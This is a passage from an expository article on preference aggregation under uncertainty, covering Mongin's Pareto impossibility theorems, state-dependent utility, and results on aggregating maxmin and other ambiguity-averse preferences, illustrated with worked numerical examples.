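The last two terms combine one person's beliefs with the other's tastes, so they represent preferences that neither Ann nor Bob has. The Pareto principle allows only ½p1u1 + ½p2u2. The two expressions are equal only if (p1 − p2)(u1 − u2) = 0, which means Ann and Bob have the same prior or the same tastes.

### Results for each Pareto condition

Mongin's results depend on which Pareto condition society satisfies and on what is independent.

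| | Pareto indifference | Semistrong or weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tastes | Society has someone's prior | Society has someone's prior | Possible only if all priors are identical |
| Independent priors | Society has someone's tastes or their reverse | Society has someone's tastes | Possible only if all tastes are identical or exact reverses |
| Both | Society copies one person, or reverses that person's ranking | Society copies one person | No solution |

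When only tastes are independent, society adopts one person's prior, and Mongin calls that person a "probability dictator". The name is a little misleading, since several people may have that prior. If Ann and Bob share a prior and Carol has a different one, society can adopt Ann and Bob's prior and any weighted sum of their utilities. Carol's utility gets no weight, but neither Ann nor Bob decides alone. In a large population, society could use the prior shared by the largest group and still respect every unanimous strict preference.

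Strong Pareto rules this out because it requires a positive weight for everyone. When tastes are independent, there are two lotteries between which everyone but Carol is indifferent. Society must then share her preference, which it can't do if her weight is zero. But if her weight is positive, society must have her prior as well as Ann and Bob's. The last cell of the table therefore has no solution, not even a dictatorship.

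The entry about exact reverses is needed for cases like the two players who compete for one prize, where society satisfied strong Pareto with a prior more extreme than either player's. If everyone strictly prefers the same lottery in at least one pair, reverses can't occur, so all tastes must be identical.

### How much people have to differ

Mongin's condition on tastes is that the utility functions are affinely independent, meaning that a1u1 + ... + anun + b = 0 only when a1, ..., an and b are all zero. Affine independence is equivalent to the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique, which is that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. For priors, the corresponding condition is linear independence, which is defined the same way but without the constant b.

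For two people these conditions are mild, requiring only that their priors differ and that their tastes be neither identical nor exactly opposed. Mongin concedes that for three or more people they become more technical and harder to interpret, and he describes algebraic independence as a convenient shortcut for the idea of diversity.

How good the shortcut is depends on the kind of decision. With m outcomes, at most m − 1 people can have affinely independent tastes, and with T states, at most T people can have linearly independent priors. A thousand residents choosing among a pool, a hall and a library therefore can't have independent tastes, however much they disagree. But if an outcome specifies what each person receives, and each person cares only about their own share, then any one person's share can change without affecting anyone else, so tastes are independent even in a population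 of millions. The theorem therefore applies fully to markets and the distribution of private goods, but much less reliably to votes on a few public projects.

Independence is also all-or-nothing, so two people whose tastes differ slightly are as independent, algebraically, as two who disagree about everything. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows what is possible if an approximate solution is enough. Suppose two people's utility functions differ by at most ε at any outcome, and society takes the plain average of their expected utilities. This average respects every unanimous preference and equals, to within ε/2, the expected utility of a single Bayesian with the first person's tastes and the average of the two priors. When tastes are close, society can therefore pool beliefs and nearly satisfy all of Mongin's conditions without a dictator, but this doesn't help people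 whose tastes are far apart.

### A compromise among three people

Mongin's 1995 paper contains an example in which tastes are not independent and a non-dictatorial solution exists. He later learned that J. Goodman had studied compromises in larger groups in a 1988 thesis. The equation makes it easy to construct another example like Mongin's. The town is again choosing between a pool, a hall and a library, on ground that may be firm or marshy. Ann and Bob are now joined by Carol, who likes the hall best and finds the pool and the library equally good.

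| | Probability of firm ground | Pool | Hall | Library | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Carol | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Society | 0.6 | 2 | 3.3 | 3 | |

Ann, Bob and Carol all have different priors and different tastes, and society's prior and tastes differ from each of theirs. Yet society's expected utility for every act is Ann's plus twice Bob's plus Carol's. For example, the act "hall if firm, pool if marshy" is worth 0.68 to Ann, 0.49 to Bob and 1.12 to Carol, and 0.68 + 2 × 0.49 + 1.12 = 2.78. Society's own prior and utilities give the same value, 0.6 × 3.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.78. Since all the weights are positive, society satisfies strong Pareto.

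The compromise works because Carol's utility function is the sum of Ann's and Bob's. We can think of Ann and Bob as caring about different things, and Carol as caring about both. The priors are then averaged separately for each thing. The weighted average of Ann's and Carol's priors is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and that of Bob's and Carol's is (2 × 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. Society can be Bayesian because the two averages agree. If tastes were independent, each average would contain only one person's prior, so the averages could agree only if the priors did.

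Other weights than those in the table also work, and society's prior can be anything strictly between 0.4 and 0.7. A prior of 0.5, for instance, requires weights of 2, 3 and 6. So the Pareto principle allows more than one compromise here, and choosing society's prior also determines how much each person counts.

But this compromise depends on Carol, whose tastes lie between Ann's and Bob's, having the most extreme prior. If her beliefs were moderate too, with a probability of 0.75 for firm ground, no prior could make the two averages agree with positive weights, and only social preferences that copied one person's would satisfy semistrong Pareto. With three or more states, compromise also requires the three priors to lie on one straight line in the space of probability distributions, which is unlikely in practice. The three-person example therefore shows that Mongin needs his technical conditions,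 but it offers little hope to groups that violate them.

### If utility depends on the state

Everything so far assumes state-independence, meaning that an outcome has the same value in every state. This is often false. In Mongin and Pivato's example, an observer prefers some income distributions to others in normal conditions, but might be indifferent between all of them in a state where climate change has destroyed almost all life on earth. Since the proof uses state-independence when it compares constant acts with acts that vary in one state, dropping the assumption seems a natural way to avoid the result.

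Without it, a person's preferences have the more general form

V(f) = Σs us(f(s)),

with a separate utility function us for each state. If society adds these up, giving each person any positive weight, the result has the same form and satisfies every Pareto condition. Mongin's Proposition 11 establishes that, given some minimal agreement among people, this is also the only way to satisfy them. The impossibility disappears, whatever people's preferences are.

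Mongin remarks that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". With state-dependent utility, preferences no longer determine a unique prior, because rescaling the utilities makes the same preferences fit any prior that gives each state a positive probability.

The town example without Carol illustrates such a society. Ann still gives firm ground a probability of 0.8, while Bob gives it 0.4. Adding their expected utilities with equal weights produces the following values, already multiplied by the probabilities.

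| | Pool | Hall | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| If firm: 0.8 × Ann's + 0.4 × Bob's | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| If marshy: 0.2 × Ann's + 0.6 × Bob's | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Society prefers the pool if the ground is firm and the library if it is marshy, although neither Ann's tastes nor Bob's depend on the ground. Ann counts twice as much as Bob if the ground is firm and a third as much if it is marshy, because each person has more influence in the states they thought likely.

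Hayashi warns that this society's prior for firm ground depends on how one writes the formula. One can describe its ranking with a prior of 0.6, the average of Ann's and Bob's, and weights that vary with the state, but a prior of 0.5 with different utilities would describe the same ranking. He does find a partial defence of 0.6. If one can compare Ann's utility with Bob's, and considers only acts that always leave the two equally well off, this society behaves exactly like a Bayesian with that prior. He admits that this is something of a cheat, but adds that the usual theory of individual choice relies on a similar one when it picks the representation in which utility is constant across states.

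### Hypothetical preferences

A more satisfactory escape would let utility vary with the state and still identify each person's prior. Economists have proposed several ways to do this, and Mongin tested the one that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind published in 1983. It relies on what people would prefer if their prior were a given distribution q instead of their own.

Suppose Dana is indifferent between a 10% chance of ice cream if it is sunny and a 30% chance if it rains. She may think sun is three times as likely as rain, she may enjoy ice cream three times as much in the sun, or her preferences may reflect a mixture of the two. Suppose also that if she thought sun and rain equally likely, she would be indifferent between a 10% chance in the sun and a 20% chance in the rain. Then ice cream must be worth twice as much to her when it is sunny. This accounts for a factor of two in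 her actual preferences. The remaining factor of 1.5 must come from her beliefs, so her prior is 0.6 for sun and 0.4 for rain.

In general, one can infer the state-dependent utilities v_s from the hypothetical preferences, because q is known. The actual preferences depend on the products p_s v_s, so one can then infer the prior by comparing the two sets of preferences. The method requires one consistency axiom, which is that the actual and hypothetical preferences must agree within any single state the person considers possible. The reason is that changing someone's beliefs should not change what they want once the state is known.

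Mongin acknowledges that the method has a conceptual weakness, since Dana may be unable to make sense of being asked what she would prefer if she held beliefs that are not hers. Jacques Drèze objected that the answers are only verbal, whereas economists usually infer preferences from choices. Mongin uses the method anyway because he finds that the alternatives identify the prior only in part, raise similar practical difficulties, or depart further from standard Bayesian theory. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) later proposed another way to separate beliefs from state-dependent utility, but it also needs hypothetical data, in the form of a whole class of conditional preferences linked by an axiom called extended Pareto.

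### The impossibility returns state by state

Suppose now that everyone, including society, answers the hypothetical questions with the same q, and that society respects unanimity in both the actual and the hypothetical preferences. Write vi(s) for person i's utility function in state s. For the actual preferences, Pareto indifference gives

p0(s)v0(s) = a1p1(s)v1(s) + ... + anpn(s)vn(s).

The hypothetical preferences all share the prior q, so they are an instance of Harsanyi's case. The common q(s) cancels, which leaves

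v0(s) = b1v1(s) + ... + bnvn(s),

with weights that may differ from the actual ones. Substituting this into the equation for actual preferences gives

[b1p0(s) − a1p1(s)]v1(s) + ... + [bnp0(s) − anpn(s)]vn(s) = 0.

If people's tastes are affinely independent in state s, every bracket must be zero. By Mongin's Proposition 12, if tastes are affinely independent in every state in some set, society's probabilities for those states must be proportional to those of any person who has weight in both sums. Society has to adopt someone's relative probabilities for the states in the set, though it may disagree with that person about the probability of the set as a whole. Under strong Pareto, everyone must already agree on the relative probabilities.

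The method also shows what was wrong with the town's solution. If Ann, Bob and society all had the same prior, society would have to give Ann and Bob the same relative weights on firm and marshy ground. But the sum of their actual expected utilities gives Ann twice Bob's weight in one state and a third of it in the other. Unanimity is hardest to dismiss when people don't disagree about beliefs, as in this hypothetical case, so it is possible but uncomfortable to reply that society needn't respect preferences people don't really have.

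A better reply is that tastes may not be independent in every state, and Mongin thinks one would hesitate to assume that they are. He imagines two vacationers. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and doesn't mind whether they picnic or swim, while the quiet one cares only about the choice between picnicking and swimming. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do, so their tastes are independent only in good weather. If there are several kinds of good weather, society must adopt one vacationer's view of their relative likelihood, but the theorem doesn't restrict society's beliefs about the relative likelihood of different kinds of bad weather in this way. Similarly, in states where only trivial sums of money are at stake, everyone's utility may be linear in money and therefore identical.

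Mongin also gives an example with three people, three states and three outcomes in which society copies nobody. Each person rules out a different state and gives each of the other two a probability of one half, while society gives each state one third. Tastes vary from state to state, but three people can't have independent tastes over three outcomes, so Proposition 12 doesn't apply. Society satisfies both equations in every state with actual weights of 4/3, 2 and 8/3 and hypothetical weights of 1 each.

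His Proposition 14 concerns tastes instead of beliefs. It applies to a set of states across which nobody's preferences change, such as excellent and fair weather. Within such a set, ordinary bets reveal people's relative probabilities, and Mongin requires the hypothetical q to match them. If people's priors over these states are linearly independent, society's tastes in them must match someone's, and under strong Pareto everyone's tastes must coincide. Constant tastes are more plausible over a small set of states, but the priors can be independent only if the set contains at least as many states as there are people.

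Mongin shows that the paradox does not return in essentially its original form when the theory identifies people's priors. Society might copy one person's beliefs about some events and another person's tastes in other events, and do neither in the rest. He still thinks a real impossibility remains, because these restrictions leave society far less freedom than the purely state-dependent case, where it can choose the weights freely. But he accepts that the restrictions are local and depend on strong technical conditions. He concludes that state-dependent utility is not the way to resolve the paradox and, with some qualification, prefers to weaken the ex ante Pareto principle instead.

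### The conflict with Savage's axioms

Savage's theory expresses state-independence through two axioms, P3 and P4. Chambers and Hayashi (2006) found in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* that each axiom conflicts with strong Pareto on its own.

P3 requires that replacing an outcome with a better one, in any event the person considers possible, makes an act better, whatever happens in other events. P4 requires that the choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. Together they let an observer infer beliefs from bets. If someone would rather win a beer when one team wins than when its rival does, they may expect the first team to win, or beer may taste better to them after that result. P3 rules out the second explanation. P4 ensures that they would still bet on the same team if the prize were vodka.

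Two pairs of bets are enough to show the conflict with P4. Suppose Ann considers event D more likely than event E, Bob considers E more likely than D, and each cares only about their own money. If the prize is $100 for Ann, she prefers to bet on D and Bob is indifferent, so by strong Pareto society prefers to bet on D. If the prize is $100 for Bob, he prefers to bet on E and Ann is indifferent, so society prefers to bet on E. Society's choice of event depends on who receives the prize, which violates P4 and means that one can't say which event society considers more likely.

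For P3, suppose society finds it equally good for Ann or Bob to receive $100. Consider an act that gives the money to Ann if D occurs and to Bob otherwise, and another that does the same with E in place of D. Ann prefers the first act because she considers D more likely than E. Bob also prefers it, because he receives the money when D doesn't occur and he considers D less likely than E. Strong Pareto therefore requires society to prefer the first act. But both acts always give one of them $100, and society finds these outcomes equally good, so by P3 it should be indifferent between the acts.

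These arguments are more direct than Mongin's because they need no weighted sums and no assumption that society maximises expected utility. But the argument against P4 requires one pair of outcomes that matters only to Ann and another that matters only to Bob, which is again a form of independent tastes. The argument against P3 requires two outcomes that Ann and Bob rank in opposite orders and that society considers equally good.

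Neither argument uses Savage's P2, the sure-thing principle, which requires that a comparison between two acts not depend on what happens in states where they give the same outcome. Ellsberg's urn choices violate this axiom, and most models of ambiguity weaken it. Weakening P2 therefore leaves the conflict in place, even though, as Hayashi observes, decision theorists tend to suspect it first when they see an impossibility under uncertainty.

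## Why a shared set of priors is not enough under ambiguity

In Mongin's theorems each person has one precise prior, and the difficulty arises because these priors differ. Harsanyi's theorem applies when people share a precise prior and differ only in their tastes. But people can also share imprecise beliefs, for instance when they all accept a scientific report that gives only a range of probabilities. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007, in print 2008) that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend to this case.

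### A prize that may go to waste

In an invented example, a prize will go to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann and Bob each care only about winning it themselves. Nobody knows whether an event E will occur. Ann and Bob both have maxmin preferences and treat every probability for E from 0.3 to 0.7 as possible.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Society, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: Ann wins | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
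| y: Bob wins | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z: nobody wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Act f gives the prize to Ann if E occurs and to Bob otherwise. The constant act c is a lottery that gives the prize to Ann with probability 0.4, to Bob with probability 0.4 and to nobody with probability 0.2.

Ann values f at 0.3, because E has a probability of 0.3 in her worst case. Bob wins only if E does not occur, so E has a probability of 0.7 in his worst case, and he also values f at 0.3. Both value c at 0.4, so by the ex ante Pareto principle, society must prefer c to f.

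Yet f always awards the prize, while c awards it only four times in five. Society gets 0.5 from f whether or not E occurs, and only 0.4 from c. It must therefore prefer f by statewise dominance, whatever it believes about E.

Unequal weights don't remove the conflict. Suppose Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, and both f and c now give Ann a 25% chance of the prize wherever they gave her the prize before. Ann values the new f at 0.075 and the new c at 0.1, while Bob still values them at 0.3 and 0.4. Society gets 0.2 from the new f in either state and 0.16 from the new c.

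If Ann and Bob instead shared the single prior 0.5, each would value f at 0.5 and prefer it to c, as society does. Under any other shared prior p, Ann would value f at p and Bob would value it at 1 − p. One of these values is at least 0.5, so they can't both prefer c.

Ann and Bob share a set of priors, but Ann evaluates f using 0.3 and Bob using 0.7, just as two Bayesians with those priors would. Economists call an agreement "spurious" if it arises only because opposed beliefs and opposed tastes cancel out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* points out that spurious unanimity can arise even when people share a belief set.

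The same example shows how much agreement on beliefs is necessary. Let Ann's probabilities for E run from lA to hA, and Bob's from lB to hB. Ann values f at lA and Bob values it at 1 − hB. If lA is less than hB, these values add up to less than 1, so some lottery gives each of them a slightly better chance than f does and still sometimes leaves the prize unawarded. If Ann and Bob swap places in f, the same conflict arises when lB is less than hA. Avoiding both conflicts requires lA to be at least hB and lB to be at least hA. All four numbers must then be equal, so Ann and Bob must have the same single probability for E. This rules out both different priors and a shared range of more than one probability.

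Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2005) traced the problem to a conflict between two kinds of monotonicity in *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty*, an earlier version of their work. The Pareto principle requires an act to rise in society's ranking when everyone evaluates it more highly, and the other condition requires it to rise when its results improve both if E occurs and if E doesn't. The two are compatible for Bayesians with a common prior, because society can add up utilities across people and across states in either order.

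### Acts that cannot serve as a hedge

Gajdos and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers many models of ambiguity, including versions in which utility depends on the state. They therefore assumed as little as possible about preferences in general, and required only that people behave like expected-utility maximisers on a small set of acts.

Fix an event E, and write (q, r) for the act that gives q if E occurs and r otherwise. A set of acts is regular for a person if it meets three conditions:

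- Any mixture of two acts in the set is also in the set.
- If q and r are in the set, mixing acts of the form (q, r) with an act from the set never changes how the person ranks them.
- If the person strictly prefers (q, t) to (r, t), they find (q, t′) at least as good as (r, t′) for any t′ in the set. This is a weak version of Savage's sure-thing principle.

The second condition means that a regular act can't serve as a hedge. Constant acts satisfy it for a person with maxmin preferences, because a constant act has the same expected utility under every prior, so mixing it into another act doesn't change the worst-case prior. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on yellow hedges a bet on black, so these bets can't belong to the same regular set. A person with a single prior never values hedging, so all acts together form a regular set for that person.

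The third condition is much weaker than Savage's principle. It applies only to acts that depend on whether one event occurs, and Ellsberg's choices do not violate it. If utility depends on the state, constant acts may fail the conditions, but acts that give the same utility in every state can often take their place.

### A measure of attitudes to ambiguity

For anyone with a regular set, Gajdos and colleagues derive a function V that represents preferences over acts of the form (q, r) and is linear under mixing with regular acts. V(q, r) is the sum of a term for q and a term for r. These terms depend on which of the two is better, so the authors call such preferences rank-dependent additive.

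Maxmin preferences show how this works. Let l and h be the lowest and highest probabilities for E in the person's set of priors, and let u be the person's utility function. Then

V(q, r) = l u(q) + (1 − l) u(r) if q is at least as good as r, and

V(q, r) = h u(q) + (1 − h) u(r) if r is at least as good as q.

In each case the person gives the better result its lowest probability. If l and h are equal, the two formulas are the same, so the ranking of q and r no longer matters.

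A single number k describes the person's attitude to ambiguity about E. For all regular acts q and r, it satisfies

V(q, r) + V(r, q) − V(q) − V(r) = k |V(q) − V(r)|.

The acts (q, r) and (r, q) together yield one q and one r in every state, just as the acts q and r do. A person with a single prior therefore gives both pairs the same total value, so k is zero. A negative k means that the person values acts less because their results depend on E, which is ambiguity aversion, and a positive k means that the person values them more for that reason. Gajdos and colleagues prove that k is zero exactly when the person is neutral towards uncertainty about E, so that mixing such acts never provides a hedge.

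To find k for maxmin preferences, suppose q is better than r. Then (q, r) is worth l u(q) + (1 − l) u(r), and (r, q) is worth (1 − h) u(q) + h u(r). Adding these and subtracting u(q) + u(r) leaves

−(h − l)[u(q) − u(r)],

so k = −(h − l). It is minus the width of the range of probabilities for E. Ann and Bob both have a k of −0.4. As a check, Ann values (x, y) and (y, x) at 0.3 each, while x and y are worth 1 and 0 to her, and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

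A person's k can differ between events. In Ellsberg's urn, someone with maxmin preferences has a k of 0 for red, whose probability is known to be 1/3, and a k of −2/3 for black, whose probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3. For Choquet expected utility, where a capacity ν replaces the prior, k is ν(E) + ν(not E) − 1, which is negative when the capacities of an event and its complement add up to less than 1.

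### The theorem

Gajdos and colleagues assume that everyone, including society, has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and a regular set of acts. They also assume "independent prospects", which means that for each person there are two acts, regular for everyone and for society, between which only that person has a preference. When constant acts are regular, this is the diversity of tastes that makes Harsanyi's weights unique. They use the weak Pareto condition.

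Their Theorem 1 states that society satisfies this condition, for acts that depend on E, if and only if two things hold:

- Society's evaluation is a weighted sum of individual evaluations, V0 = λ1V1 + ... + λnVn + μ, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.
- If two or more people have positive weight, every one of them has a k of zero.

Society can therefore either add up the preferences of people who are neutral towards ambiguity or copy one person's preferences. It can't combine the preferences of someone who is averse to ambiguity with anyone else's, even a neutral person's. So a society that is averse to ambiguity must copy one person's preferences, which makes that person a dictator.

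Harsanyi assumed that people maximise expected utility, but here a form of it follows from the theorem. Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin had noticed the same reversal in a related model. Gajdos and colleagues quote their comment that Harsanyi apparently "did not realize the logical power of his own framework".

The theorem does not rule out aggregating the preferences of Bayesians who have different priors. Each of them has a k of zero, so Mongin's solution, in which society's utility depends on the state, is still available. This solution does not work under ambiguity, because Theorem 1 already lets everyone's utility vary with the state and still excludes people whose k is not zero.

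### Why everyone who counts must be neutral

The first step of the proof shows that society's evaluation must be a weighted sum. Maxmin preferences are not linear in general, but they are linear on mixtures of an uncertain act with constant acts. A general version of Harsanyi's theorem by De Meyer and Mongin therefore gives the weights within each set of mixtures of one uncertain act with regular acts. All these sets contain the same regular acts, and independent prospects makes the weights on those acts unique, so the same weights apply to all of them.

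The second step shows that k must be zero. In the prize example, only Ann cares about the difference between x (she wins) and z (nobody wins). So when society evaluates acts that give x or z, it follows Ann's evaluation, scaled by her weight, and must have the same k as Ann. The same reasoning with y and z shows that society must have Bob's k. Everyone with a positive weight therefore has society's k, which is −0.4 in the example.

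With equal weights, society values x and y equally, at 0.5 each. The right-hand side of the equation for society's k is then zero, whatever k is, so (x, y) and (y, x) must be worth 1 in total. But Ann and Bob both value each act at 0.3, so the weighted sum of their values is also 0.3 for each act, and the total is only 0.6. The gap of 0.4 equals the width of their shared range and disappears only if the range shrinks to a point. If the weights are unequal, one can again scale down the prize of the person who counts for more, so that society is indifferent between x and y, and repeat the argument.

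When people share a set of priors, a similar argument works for any number of them and doesn't need independent prospects. Let q and r be two lotteries that society finds equally good, and let p be a probability strictly between l and h. Compare the act (q, r) with a lottery that gives q with probability p and r otherwise. Under the act, those who prefer q get it with probability l in their worst case, which is less than p, and those who prefer r get it with probability 1 − h in theirs, which is less than 1 − p. Both groups therefore prefer the lottery. Society finds the results of the two options equally good in every state, so by dominance it must prefer the act if the lottery is made slightly worse. If the change is small enough, everyone who strictly preferred the lottery still does.

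To avoid this conflict, at least one person must be indifferent between q and r whenever society is, so that person's tastes must match society's or be their exact reverse. This makes the problem harder to avoid than Mongin's. If a thousand residents are choosing between a pool, a hall and a library, Mongin's theorem may allow a compromise. But if they share a range of probabilities, society can't respect all their strict agreements unless its tastes match one resident's or are their exact reverse.

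### Identical betting preferences

Gajdos and colleagues allow utility to depend on the state, so they can't identify people's beliefs from their preferences or say directly that two people share a set of priors. Instead, they compare how people bet on an event E. Let (q, r) be the bet that gives q if E happens and r otherwise. Suppose a person prefers q to r, and finds (q, r) exactly as good as a lottery that gives q with probability α and r otherwise. Suppose the person also finds (r, q) exactly as good as a lottery that gives r with probability β and q otherwise. Two people have the same betting preferences on E if they have the same α and the same β, even when they want different prizes.

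For a maxmin person, α is the lowest probability of E and β is the highest, so people who share a set of priors have the same betting preferences on every event. In general, k equals α − β, so people with the same betting preferences have the same k. Theorem 1 does not require people's ks to differ, so aggregation remains impossible when everyone has the same betting preferences, unless everyone is neutral towards uncertainty on E (Corollary 1).

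Harsanyi's theorem holds for Bayesians who share a single prior but can fail when their priors differ. If each person's beliefs instead consist of a set of probability distributions, sharing the same set is not enough for the theorem to hold under the unrestricted Pareto principle.

Economists often model a whole population as one "representative agent". Gajdos and colleagues conclude from this result that a representative agent with maxmin preferences "does not make much sense", even for a population that shares one set of priors.

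One could keep the weighted sum by dropping the weak sure-thing principle for society, but this would give up statewise dominance. Others weaken the Pareto principle. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, for example, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) consider events whose probabilities everyone almost agrees on.

### Other attitudes to ambiguity

Theorem 1 does not cover the smooth model, in which a curved function φ represents dislike of ambiguity. Mixing an act with a constant act moves its utilities to a different part of the curve, where the penalty for ambiguity may be larger or smaller. Constant acts therefore don't satisfy the second condition for a regular set. Gajdos and colleagues give an example in which the conflict still arises.

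In the equal-weight version of their example, Ann and Bob both give weight one half to the possibility that E is certain and one half to the possibility that it is impossible. One act gives Bob a 25% chance of the prize if E occurs and Ann a 25% chance otherwise. The alternative is a lottery that gives each of them a 12.5% chance. Society's utility is the same under both options in every state, so it is indifferent. But Ann and Bob both dislike not knowing which of them will have the 25% chance, and both strictly prefer the lottery. If φ is the square root, for example, Ann values the act at

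[½√0 + ½√0.25]² = 0.0625,

which is half the lottery's value of 0.125. The argument works for any φ that curves downwards, and it doesn't matter whether Ann's and Bob's curves are the same. Gajdos and colleagues conjectured that a more general impossibility lay behind the example.

In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) proved an impossibility theorem for a class of preferences that includes maxmin, Choquet and smooth preferences. Preferences in this class are complete, transitive and continuous, obey the independence axiom for lotteries and satisfy statewise dominance. Zuber uses a strict form of dominance, in which an improvement in any single state makes an act better. This excludes people who allow a state to have zero probability. He also assumes independent prospects.

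Under these conditions, society can belong to the same class and satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone has subjective expected utility preferences with the same prior. Society then maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Strong Pareto also rules out simply adopting one person's preferences as society's.

The proof starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. Each cell contains the utility vis that person i gets in state s. Society can evaluate the table in two ways. By the Pareto principle, it is enough to know how each person evaluates their own row. By statewise dominance, it is enough to know how good each column is for society, and Harsanyi's theorem for lotteries makes this a weighted sum of the cells in the column. Both routes must lead to the same ranking, so

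W(I1(row 1), ..., In(row n)) = I0(column 1, ..., column S),

where Ii is the rule by which person i evaluates a row, W combines people, and I0 is society's rule for combining states. For continuous and increasing functions, this equation holds for all tables only if society's value is a sum of separate contributions from the cells, up to a change of scale. Since each column is already a weighted sum, a cell can contribute only a multiple πsaivis of its utility, plus a constant, where ai is the person's weight and πs depends only on the state. Rescaled to add up to 1, the πs become probabilities. They are the same in every row, so everyone must have the same prior.

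Zuber notes that Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion in a more general framework that needed extra assumptions about which alternatives are available. Zuber's result replaces axiom P3 in Chambers and Hayashi's argument with the weaker requirement of statewise dominance, and it applies even when people have the same beliefs.

Zuber's theorem also closes a gap in Theorem 1. Consider someone who values every act halfway between its worst-case and best-case expected utility. If the probability of E ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, this person values a bet on E and a bet against it at 0.5 each, so k is zero. The same is true for every event, however wide the range. Theorem 1 covers only acts that depend on whether one event occurs, so it can't distinguish this person from a Bayesian. Zuber's theorem compares acts across all the states and excludes this person unless their preferences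 are those of a Bayesian.

### When everyone has the same tastes

All these conflicts arise only when people want different things. If Ann and Bob both wanted Ann to win, each would use their lowest probability of E to evaluate an act that gives her the prize if E occurs. Gajdos and colleagues point out that society can then take a weighted average of people's evaluations, even if they bet differently. If Ann's range for E is 0.3 to 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4 to 0.6, an equally weighted average gives society maxmin preferences with a range of 0.35 to 0.65.

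This case arises when a decision-maker consults experts who use her utility function and differ only in their beliefs. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives the example of an investor whose project will fail if the climate warms by three or four degrees. Each expert reports a set of priors, and the experts and the investor all value acts by maxmin expected utility.

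Their rule uses a set Λ of possible weightings of the experts. If Ji(f) is expert i's value for act f, the investor values it at

J0(f) = min over λ in Λ of λ1J1(f) + ... + λnJn(f).

Crès and colleagues show that this is the same as building a set of priors and then applying maxmin expected utility. The set contains every weighted average of one prior from each expert's set, with weights from Λ. If Λ contains only one weighting, the investor averages the experts' evaluations. If it contains every weighting, her set includes every prior that any expert considers possible.

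That second choice ignores how many experts hold each view. If nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, the range is 0.1 to 0.4, and reversing the numbers of experts doesn't change it. A smaller Λ can reflect those numbers. If the dissenter's weight can be anything from 5% to 15% and the other nine share the rest equally, the range is 0.355 to 0.385. With the numbers of experts reversed, it is 0.115 to 0.145.

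Unanimity alone does not imply this rule. Suppose there are two states, and one expert considers the first at least as likely as the second, while the other thinks the reverse. An investor who gives each state a probability of one half respects every unanimous preference, but she has no doubt about the probabilities when both experts do. Crès and colleagues object that this certainty rests on "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts".

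They exclude it with an axiom called expert uncertainty aversion. If, for some set of weights, every expert values an act at least as highly as the weighted average of their own values for several other acts, the investor must do so too. The axiom implies unanimity and holds exactly when the investor follows the rule with some closed, convex set Λ. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* derives the same kind of rule from ordinary unanimity by requiring one procedure to work for many different panels. The investor's value for an act may depend only on the experts' values for that act.

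If all the experts have the same set of priors, the rule gives the investor that set, whatever Λ is. A shared set is therefore enough when people also share their tastes.

Nascimento (2012), in *The ex-ante aggregation of opinions under uncertainty*, obtains a broader result for people who rank lotteries the same way but may have almost any attitude to ambiguity. If society's preferences satisfy a convexity axiom, the collective rule is a compromise between a utilitarian criterion, which averages people's evaluations, and a Rawlsian one, which uses the lowest evaluation. Under the stronger independence axiom, the rule must be utilitarian.

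These results suit panels of advisers better than societies because they assume that people have exactly the same preferences over lotteries. Zuber finds this assumption restrictive. It rules out any dispute over who should get a prize or whether a town should build a pool or a library, which is the kind of dispute Harsanyi's theorem was meant for.

### When people decline to choose

The conflict depends partly on the fact that maxmin preferences rank every pair of acts. In the prize example, the probability that Ann wins is between 0.3 and 0.7 under f and exactly 0.4 under c. In Bewley's model, a person prefers one act to another only if it is better under every prior, so neither Ann nor Bob would rank f and c, and the Pareto principle would not constrain the social ranking of the two. Under maxmin, they both prefer c only because each evaluates f using the prior least favorable to them,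 which is the most favorable prior for the other.

But the conflict returns if society has to respect shared hesitation as well as shared preference. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* studies a "Pareto*" principle for people with Bewley's preferences, under which society cannot find one act at least as good as another if nobody does.

In the paper's example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives both of them a utility of 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second the reverse. Both consider any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 possible. At a probability of 0.8, the reform's expected utility for the first politician is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10. At 0.2, it is also 10 for the second. So neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good, and by Pareto* society may not conclude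 it either. Yet with equal weights the reform gives society −20 in both states. This time each politician relies on their best case, again at opposite ends of the same range.

The general result is as severe as the one for maxmin preferences. If tastes are independent, a society that satisfies Pareto* can give positive weight to two or more people only if they share a single prior. If everyone shares a set of more than one prior, society must adopt one person's tastes. But Pareto* is easier to reject than the ordinary Pareto principle, since people who decline to rank two options have expressed no preference between them.

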